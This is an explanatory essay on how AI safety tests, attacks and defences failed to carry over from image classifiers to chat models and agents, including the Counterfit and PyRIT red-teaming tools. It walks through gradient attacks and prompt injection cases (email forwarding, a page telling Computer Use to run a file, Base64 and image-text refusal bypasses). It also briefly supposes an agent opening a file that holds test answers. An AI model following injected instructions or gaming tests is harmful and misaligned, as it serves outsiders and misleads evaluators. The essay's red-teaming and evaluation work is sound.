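# Why AI safety tools built for one paradigm fail to carry over to the next

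## Safety tools and the three kinds of AI system they were built for

Safety tools are the attacks, defences, benchmarks and test programs that people use to measure or improve the safety of AI systems. One tool might search for inputs that make a system misbehave, while another measures how often the system resists them. Researchers built many of these tools for image classifiers, which name what is in a picture. They then turned to language models that chat, and later to agents, which are language models that can act through other software. After each change, much of the earlier work no longer measured what mattered for the safety of the new systems.

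A paradigm here means a kind of AI system together with the usual way of building and using it. Image classifiers, chat language models and agents are three paradigms in this sense. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, used the word more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, he meant either a piece of research that other scientists take as their model, or all the theories, values, instruments and techniques that a scientific community commits itself to.

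### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes in a picture as a row of numbers that record the brightness of each point, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Formally, it is a function f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of inputs and k is the number of possible labels. The classifier can only output a label, so it affects the world only through whatever engineers have connected to that label, such as a car's brakes.

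*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to attacks and terminology, describes how researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs. In well-known attacks of this type, a classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, although any driver would still have recognized it.

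The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took photographs that a leading classifier of the day labelled correctly and changed them too little for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled every altered picture shown in the paper an ostrich. Across 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

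Such changes do far more damage than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right after deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large. Testing a classifier on blurry or noisy pictures is therefore a poor way to tell how it will hold up under attack, because finding the worst case takes a deliberate search.

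Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently arrived at much the same method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The work is from 2013, though the online copy dates from 2017. They called these evasion attacks and mainly targeted software that detects malicious PDF files. Vassilev and colleagues trace similar attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

### Chat language models

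A chat language model takes in text and produces text. Its input is usually a single sequence containing the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and perhaps some documents. Its output is not limited to a fixed list of options. The model affects the world through the people who read its answers, so developers worry about what those answers contain and use refusal training to teach the model to decline harmful requests.

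A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Typically, a user whose request was refused asks again within an invented scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) recounts that many users reported that this worked soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

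Prompt injection arose instead from the way companies build products on language models, which is to write an instruction and paste a stranger's text after it. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was told to translate a passage into French but followed a competing instruction inside the passage. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed a name for the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He borrowed it from SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a form and the website runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models offer no dependable way to do this, and by April 2023 Willison thought one might be impossible with current designs. A recruitment startup had already released a Twitter bot that replied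 to any mention of remote work, and strangers quickly used prompt injection to make it threaten to overthrow the president.

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intentions of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the intentions of the user. Testing for jailbreaks therefore requires judging whether an answer is harmful, while testing for prompt injection requires judging whether the user wanted what happened. The act itself may be innocent, so forwarding an email is only a problem if the owner of the mailbox never asked for it.

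### Agents

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through other software, such as a browser, a file system or an email account. In the loop Vassilev and colleagues describe, a program prompts the model, reads the output to see which function the model has selected and with what inputs, calls that function, and adds the result to the next prompt. Each function call is known as a tool call. An agent can therefore change files, mailboxes and websites before anyone reads its output, and most of its tool calls bring in more text, some of it written by strangers.

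Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which the attacker never touches the system, but leaves instructions in a web page or an email that a model is likely to read. This has become the main meaning of prompt injection. From here on, the term means planting instructions in material a model reads so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user.

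In the simplest example, someone sends a message instructing an email assistant to forward certain emails to them, and the assistant does so. The mailbox's owner has done nothing except receive the message. Willison also pointed to a 2024 demonstration against Computer Use, a trial system in which Anthropic's model Claude operated a desktop computer. On a web page, the security researcher Johann Rehberger simply asked the computer to download a file and launch it.

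The two transitions overlapped. Image classifiers dominated research on attacks from 2013 until the early 2020s. Attention moved to chat models in 2022 and 2023, after prompt injection was named and ChatGPT was released. The move to agents began in the same months, with ChatGPT plugins and the open-source project Auto-GPT in 2023, followed by systems such as Computer Use in 2024. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as still in its early stages. They also reported that predictive systems, which include image classifiers, still accounted for most industrial uses of AI.

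### How a test describes an attack

Every test of this kind depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues spelled out these parts for their PDF detectors. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as harmless, preferably by a wide margin, because a small adjustment to the detector would catch a file that barely passes. The attacker may know everything about the detector or only its general type, and can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any. A detector that survives under one threat model may fail under another, so a score means very little without a threat model.

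An attacker's knowledge of a model depends largely on access. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal values, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the service reveals a score for every possible output or only the final answer. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers use it anyway to find out how much damage an attack could do. Limiting access also protects a system less than it might seem to. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute, and then tries the result on the real system. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another trained on different pictures.

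Tests also differ in whether the attack is tailored to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance and reused regardless of the defence. It is often a list of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Static attacks require few resources and are easy to repeat, but Nasr and colleagues argue that withstanding them is not convincing evidence of robustness, since a real attacker can study a defence before choosing an attack.

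The usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. These two shares can be far apart. Suppose attempts are independent and each has a 2 percent chance of success. If the attacker gets 50 attempts at each test case and needs only one to work, the rate per test case is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gap will vary, but the same system can look nearly safe or badly broken depending on whether the tester counts attempts or test cases.

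### Six assumptions

Anyone who relies on a safety tool also relies on six assumptions about the system and its attackers. Many of the contrasts below come from *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models than they were with classifiers.

1. Access: the tester can see whatever the tool needs. A gradient attack, which searches for a harmful input by following the slope of the model's error, needs the model's weights, and many companies keep those private. Some also update their models without announcing it, so two testers may not have tested the same system.

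2. The attacker's limits: the tester knows how far an attacker can go. A common rule for images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3 percent. Some such rule is necessary, because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Jailbreaks have no natural equivalent. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the user typed, so researchers almost always allow any text at all.

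3. The test of success: a clear rule settles whether an attack worked. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas no formal rule settles whether a paragraph is harmful.

4. The search for attacks: a program can find attacks close to the worst possible. For image classifiers this was true, and automated attacks did better than people. But nobody can change a word by 3 percent, and Rando and colleagues report that attacks written by hand still beat automated ones against language models.

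5. The unit tested: the tool examines a large enough piece of behaviour. That is one image for a classifier, often a whole conversation for a chat model, and a whole run for an agent. A tool that scores single replies would pass an email agent that forwards the inbox to a stranger and then writes its user a polite summary.

6. A passive system: the system neither recognises the test nor affects it. A classifier gives the same pixels the same label in a laboratory and in a car. An agent that can open files might open the one that holds the answers.

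Some of these assumptions, such as the pixel limit, were doubtful from the start. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation, so a test built around tiny pixel changes would have missed these attacks.

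The assumptions can also fail separately. If a developer publishes a language model's weights, a tester has full access to the model, as with a classifier, but still has no simple rule for what counts as harm.

### Code, method and principle

For the same reason, a tool can carry over in part. Each tool has code, a method (the procedure that the code carries out) and a principle (the reason for thinking that the procedure measures safety). The code for a gradient attack on images adjusts pixel values, so it does not work on sentences, which have no pixels. The method can survive with changes. Researchers estimate slopes in a language model's numerical representations of words and then move to actual words nearby, although Nasr and colleagues consider the current versions unreliable. The principle that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works needs no change. Nasr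 and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883.

Code can also keep running after it stops measuring what it was meant to measure. A list of old jailbreaks can be run on any chat model to find the percentage that succeed. If recent models have learned to refuse everything on the list, that percentage will be low even for a model that is vulnerable to a new attack. This failure is harder to notice than a crash because the test still returns a result.

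The threat model of Biggio and colleagues has lasted much better than their code would have. Twelve years later, Vassilev and colleagues still sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, including attacks on systems that write text and send email. Greshake and colleagues grouped prompt injection attacks by threat, such as fraud or data theft, rather than by technique, because they expected both the techniques and the models to improve.

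## Robustness tests for image classifiers

Image classifiers were the first AI systems for which researchers built a full set of safety tools. By 2020, researchers had an agreed threat model, a standard attack, a defence that partly withstood it and a public leaderboard. They had also learned that most published defences did not work, usually because the inventors had tested them against attacks that were too weak.

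Much of this research used two small collections of pictures. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each only 32 by 32 pixels. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The best ordinary classifiers label more than 99 percent of either collection correctly, so the pictures themselves don't make the tests hard.

### The pixel limit

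Under the usual rule for CIFAR-10, the attacker may raise or lower each number in a test photograph by at most 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε with ε = 8/255, where x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number. The attacker has white-box access, knows how the defence works, and wins if the classifier outputs any wrong label.

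*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, explains the reasoning behind such limits. A change this small should not alter what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct and a program can score the results. A much looser limit would make the test meaningless. An attacker who could move every pixel value by half the scale could turn every picture the same flat grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

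Testers report a classifier's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy, which is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one. True robust accuracy is the accuracy that would remain under the best possible attack, so every measured figure is an upper bound, and a test with a weak attack overestimates it.

### One step of the attack

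Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent as the standard attack. It repeats a single step:

x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

Here x is the current picture and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts the picture to raise it. The gradient ∇L gives how steeply the loss rises with each pixel value. Taking its sign keeps only the direction, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value beyond the limit back to it.

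For example, a classifier might compute the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.5 from three brightness values and output "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A picture of a cat with the values (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) scores 0.30, so it is labeled correctly. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score by darkening the first and third values and brightening the second, so the signs are (−1, +1, −1). With α = 2/255, each step lowers the score by 12 × 2/255, or about 0.094. After three steps the score is 0.018 and the label is still "cat". After the fourth it is −0.076 and the label is "dog". The picture is now (0.469, 0.431, 0.569), and every value has moved by exactly 8/255. A fifth step would exceed the 8/255 limit, and the projection would undo it.

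Real pictures are much easier to attack because they contain many more numbers. If all 3,072 weights of a linear classifier were the same size, the 3,072 small effects of a deliberate change would add up, whereas those of a random change would mostly cancel out. The deliberate change would move the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as a typical random one. This helps explain why the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues studied coped much better with noise than with attacks.

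A neural network is not linear, so the attack could get stuck at a harmless change to the picture and miss a more damaging one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better, though they accepted that rare points with higher loss might exist.

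### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as a defence. In adversarial training, developers attack the classifier while they are training it and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each picture x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that maximizes the loss. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss over pictures. Nobody can solve either half exactly, so developers approximate the maximum with a few steps of projected gradient descent.

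Training on CIFAR-10 used seven attack steps per picture, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1 percent against a single large step, 50.0 percent against seven small ones and 45.8 percent against twenty. A network trained only on single-step attacks with the same limit learned to handle those but had no resistance to the longer attack.

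### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks need useful gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes those gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose the developer of the three-value classifier rounds each brightness to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The picture (0.54, 0.44, 0.64) becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), which scores 0.30 and gets the label "cat". Rounding removes the effect of a very small change to any value, so every slope is zero and projected gradient descent never changes the picture. A tester would see perfect robustness. Yet raising the second value from 0.44 to 0.46 makes it round to 0.5, and the score drops to −0.30. The classifier has become easier to fool, because a change of 0.02 in one value is now enough to change the label.

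*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the classifier with the rounding in place but calculates the gradients as if the rounding were not there. In the example, two steps of 2/255 then find the mistake. Other defences use randomness to obscure their gradients, and there the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Still others run the picture through such a long chain of computation that the gradients shrink to nothing or blow up, which the attacker can avoid by searching over a different set of variables.

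Masking also leaves traces in the results. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't, because the stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can. If the weaker attacker does better, the stronger attack is not working properly. Carlini and colleagues compiled a long list of such checks. For example, accuracy should fall as the limit on changes to the image gets looser, and should reach the level of guessing when the limit is very loose. They also warned readers not to follow the list mindlessly, since a worthless defence could pass every check.

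### Defences that failed between 2017 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. A detector is meant to reject altered pictures, not to label them correctly. Five added no protection against attacks tailored to them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as MNIST digits. One detector caught 99 percent of the pictures from weak attacks. The best version of it that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent of the pictures from a stronger attack not designed to evade it, and also rejected 28 percent of harmless pictures. An attack tailored to the detector evaded it completely.

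Another detector relied on the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always pure black until the usual attacks leave faint traces of grey there. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame.

A year later Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers, and none offered a proof. Seven defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, adversarial training and a close relative of it, held up.

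Researchers responded by testing more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no new defences were tested with an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences, almost all tested this way, and defeated every one. Often the developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

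| Defence | How it works | Score in the original paper | Score under a tailored attack | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each brightness into a row of ones and zeros | 80% accuracy | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more typical one nearby | 46% accuracy | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and margins at random | 32.8% accuracy | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
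| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| The Odds Are Odd | Rejects pictures whose scores shift too much under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Tramèr and colleagues |

Two of these defences, thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All, made classifiers less robust when added to adversarial training. A classifier with adversarial training alone kept about 47 percent accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. With thermometer encoding, the masking weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier never learned to resist a strong one.

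Tramèr and colleagues also found a classifier with so much built-in randomness that it mislabelled an unaltered picture 5 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

### A one-character change

The problem continued despite these lessons. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, which filters each picture before classifying it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that the Sabre paper reported about 93 percent accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That accuracy is impossible, because such an attack can turn every picture the same grey. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, GPT-4 also flagged the result as impossible.

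The fault was in the test code, which replaced Sabre's usable gradients with a poor approximation. Removing the approximation took one line and reduced robust accuracy to 0 percent. Three more versions of the code followed, and Carlini broke each of them with a similarly small edit. In the fourth version, Sabre's own test attack raised accuracy to 100 percent. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by putting a minus sign in front of its step size, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

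He showed the same trick in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The classifier's accuracy was 92 percent with no attack, about 100 percent under the authors' attack, and 5 percent after a one-character change to that attack. The defence itself did not change, so it had been this weak all along. The talk does not name the defence, but the details match Sabre.

Sabre's developers replied that they had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. They also argued that even if a damaging change must exist in theory, a given attack may not find it. That is true, but it only supports a claim about the attacks on their list, and a security claim has to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

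### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Much of the trouble arose because researchers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, leaves them nothing to tune. It combines four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent with different loss functions, a third gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, which posed no threat to the classifiers under test.

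RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts entries in order to keep out defences that merely break gradients, but exempts those that come with a proof. Its maintainers also invite researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly in case new defences overfit to AutoAttack. These precautions matter because the Sabre paper also used AutoAttack and still reported high robustness.

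*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the leaderboard's 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues, has the highest robust accuracy at 75.28 percent, with 93.6 percent clean accuracy. One of the stronger classifiers of 2019 scores 59.53 percent under the same attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which appeared a month before *VanillaBench*, ranks a different classifier first, possibly because it used an older copy of the leaderboard.

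None of the 98 entries is newer than 2024. Carlini had already said in his talk that progress had plateaued after, by his estimate, more than nine thousand papers. The best classifier still gets one picture in four wrong on a task that a small child would find easy. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and does not transfer between threat models.

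### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can only show that four particular attacks failed, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. The best-known certified defence for image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019.

The developer starts with an ordinary classifier and makes many copies of the picture to be labelled. Each copy gets its own random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Suppose that label wins with probability p. The two-class bound treats all the other labels as a single rival with probability 1 − p, and guarantees that the answer stays the same for any change to the picture shorter than

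R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, which the proof shows is a flat boundary between pictures with the winning label and all others. If 90 percent of the noisy copies land on the winning label's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture towards the boundary by less than that still leaves more than half of the copies on that side. In practice p comes from a finite sample, so developers use a cautious estimate, and the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

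The guarantee is based on the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), while the pixel limit applies to each number separately. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, far more than 0.64. A radius of 0.64 covers changes of just under 3/255 to every number. Covering 8/255 with the same noise would require the winning label to get more than 99.97 percent of the copies. Adding more noise increases σ but also makes the copies harder to label, which lowers p.

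Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs of robustness where they were available, but pointed out that these cover only the pictures someone has checked. In 2019 the best defences without proofs also appeared far more robust than those with them. Smoothing has the advantage of needing only the classifier's answers, not its gradients, which later made it attractive to people working on text.

### Whether the threat was realistic

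These results all concern an attacker who makes tiny changes to somebody else's picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would be limited to such changes, and found no compelling example. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because viewers want to watch the match and will put up with the cropping. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

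Gilmer and colleagues also thought the limit was a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change by that measure. They objected to presenting work on small changes as security research, but not to studying such changes for other reasons.

Carlini and colleagues largely conceded the point about realism but defended limiting attackers to tiny changes as a first test. They argued that a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing it does not show that the classifier is safe. This is convincing when realistic attackers can also make tiny changes, since having more options cannot make them less effective. It is less convincing when an attacker can put stickers on a road sign but cannot adjust every pixel the camera records.

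Classifiers that pass the test also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench scored 7.6 points lower on these images, on average, than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. A car meets many more ordinary stop signs than doctored ones, and Gilmer and colleagues doubted that trading accuracy for robustness in this way would make it safer.

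### What the tests took for granted

Getting the code was rarely a problem, because the people who proposed defences were mostly academics who shared their work. The code for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was public or available on request. Testing took much longer when code was missing. For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as evaluating them.

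A single number set the attacker's limits, and everyone could apply it in the same way, whether or not it described a real attacker. Success was almost as easy to judge, except on datasets with very similar labels. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has separate labels for many breeds of dog, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not really a security failure. Athalye and colleagues therefore counted an attack on ImageNet as successful only if the classifier gave a particular wrong label that they had picked at random.

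The assumption that a search would find the strongest attacks caused the most trouble. Gradient descent seemed to find attacks close to the worst case for ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, but it failed without warning when a defence masked the gradients. An expert could usually fix the attack, and Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether a new defence worked. He did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

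Each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 was a separate trial, and nothing that happened in one trial affected the next.

The classifier itself was passive, but its developers could fit it to the test, as happened with the networks that learned to resist only single-step attacks.

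## Microsoft's Counterfit and its replacement, PyRIT

Many attacks on classifiers are available as free code, but a company has to connect them to its own systems to use them. In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free program that made this easier. Counterfit did not suit the generative AI products later tested by Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, so Microsoft released a different program, PyRIT, less than three years after Counterfit.

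Microsoft announced Counterfit in May 2021. The company had surveyed 28 organisations, and 25 of them lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Counterfit began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one model. Microsoft's red team was using it routinely by the time it was released.

### How Counterfit worked

Counterfit was a layer on top of existing attack libraries. According to the documentation for MITRE's *ARSENAL*, a related security tool, these were IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, TextAttack and AugLy. The *Counterfit* code page lists 50 attacks on images and 19 on text. More than half of the image attacks are ordinary edits, such as blurring a picture or pasting an emoji on it.

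To attack a model, the user first wrote a short piece of code called a target, which passed inputs to the model and returned its answers. Johann Rehberger wrote one in 2021 for a classifier that recognises huskies. Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* shows that he had to declare the image size and the two possible labels, "husky" and "not_husky", and have the target return a score for each. Counterfit then altered a photograph of a plush rabbit until the classifier labelled it a husky, although the resulting image was badly distorted.

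Microsoft called Counterfit "model agnostic" and said it aimed to be "data agnostic" too, since it accepted text and images. But this flexibility applied to the model's inputs. The only text target supplied with Counterfit was a classifier that labeled film reviews positive or negative, and the attack changed the spelling of a few words until the label changed.

### One attack on a handwritten digit

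A tutorial that Microsoft's Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda helped to revise uses Counterfit on a classifier of handwritten digits. The attack, HopSkipJump, needs only the classifier's labels. It starts from a picture of a 5 and works like this:

1. Find any picture that the classifier does not label 5. Random noise will often do.
2. Blend it with the original, halving the gap each time, until the blend sits on the boundary where the label changes.
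3. Make many slightly different copies of the blend and see which ones the classifier labels 5. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from 5, which is what a gradient would have provided.
4. Take a step in that direction, blend back towards the original to get a picture that resembles it more closely, and return to step 3.

The tutorial allows 50 rounds. The number of copies grows with the square root of the round number, from 100 in the first round to 707 in the last, for a total of about 23,900. Counterfit reported 24,552 queries, so the attack used nearly all of them to estimate directions. The attack took 7.6 seconds. The classifier labelled the original picture a 5 with 99.90 percent confidence and the altered one a 3 with 99.83 percent confidence.

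Counterfit recorded a success because the label had changed. It left the user to decide whether the picture still looked like a 5.

This procedure does not work on a chatbot. There is no sentence halfway between two other sentences, and a chatbot's answers have no labels for a program to compare. The same prompt can also produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, so a single reply does not show which side of a boundary the prompt is on. The procedure would also be slow, since 24,552 queries would take almost seven hours if each reply took one second.

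### Why Microsoft started again

Microsoft's red team began testing generative AI in 2022, using one-off scripts that later became PyRIT, but Microsoft did not drop Counterfit at once. In March 2023 MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, announced that it and Microsoft had built Counterfit into a tool for simulating attacks on company networks, and that both planned to keep adding new techniques. A March 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to Counterfit's public code to 4 October 2023. Ecosyste.ms dates the PyRIT repository to 12 December 2023.

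Microsoft announced PyRIT in February 2024. The company wrote that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning, but that for generative AI "the underlying principles and the threat surface had changed". It described how the work differed but did not list the principles. Testers now had to look for biased, harmful or invented content as well as security failures. Repeating an attack could give a different result. The products varied widely, from standalone chatbots to features inside other software, and some handled audio, images or video.

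Microsoft gave this explanation of its own decision in an announcement promoting PyRIT. But it is consistent with the dates and with the design of Counterfit, which could handle only answers in the form of a label or a score.

### The parts of PyRIT

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components. Some have a rough equivalent in Counterfit, but the scorers do not.

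| Part of PyRIT | What it does | Nearest part of Counterfit |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Send a prompt to a model, or place text in an email or web page that a model may read | Targets, which had to return labels or scores |
| Datasets | Supply harmful requests and known jailbreaks | Sample pictures, reviews or records |
| Converters | Rewrite a prompt, for example by translating it, encoding it or turning it into an image | Image edits and word changes |
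| Orchestrators | Combine the other parts into an attack, which may last many turns | Attack algorithms, which altered one sample |
| Scorers | Decide whether a reply counts as a success | None; a changed label was enough |
| Memory | Stores conversations, so that later messages can build on earlier ones | Logs of queries |

Counterfit's attacks were meant to leave a picture recognisable, but a PyRIT converter may turn a request into text that few people could read, such as Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. The converter's purpose is only to produce a request that the model can interpret and does not refuse.

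In a multi-turn attack, PyRIT uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model reads each reply and writes the next message, and a scorer checks whether it has reached its goal. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, a game by Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT got through the first four of ten levels. Gandalf treated every message as the start of a new conversation, while the attacker could learn from its earlier attempts.

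A scorer can be a fixed rule, an ordinary classifier or an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides whether another model's output counts as harmful or as a success. In the Gandalf test, an LLM judge looked for a password in each reply, but it was not strict. On level three, the chatbot spelled out the password, WAVELENGTH, without the second E, and the judge still recorded a success. In one conversation on level two, the judge accepted a list of the letters in the password. Counterfit could not have made this mistake, because it only checked whether two labels differed.

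Microsoft also used PyRIT before it released Phi-3, a family of small language models. Over six weeks, the red team tested candidate models in 15 categories of harm while the developers retrained them to fix what the team found. The share of harmful replies fell in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues caution that the percentages are inflated because the team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful replies. Because the team's findings guided the retraining, the drop is weaker evidence about attacks the team did not try.

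### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024 the red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is that "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Gradient attacks take a lot of computation, and simple techniques often worked as well and sometimes better. The report bases this comparison on the team's experience and gives no success rates for either approach.

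One model that accepted pictures and text usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but it often complied when the same kind of request was written on a picture, and this attack required no search.

Other weaknesses lay outside the model. One operation used prompt injection to identify a product's internal functions and make the product write a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private data. Another found that a video-processing service relied on an outdated component that let a specially made video file reach internal systems. That flaw was an ordinary software bug that no improvement to the model would have fixed.

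The team also looked for harm that occurs without an attacker, which a tool that only measures resistance to attack would miss. It held conversations while posing as a user in distress. It also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender, and people labelled the gender of the figures in 50 images per prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to produce it.

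Attacks that fail can be misleading too. A small model may resist a request in Base64 only because it cannot read Base64, and the same attack may work on a larger model. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a lack of ability instead of good safety training.

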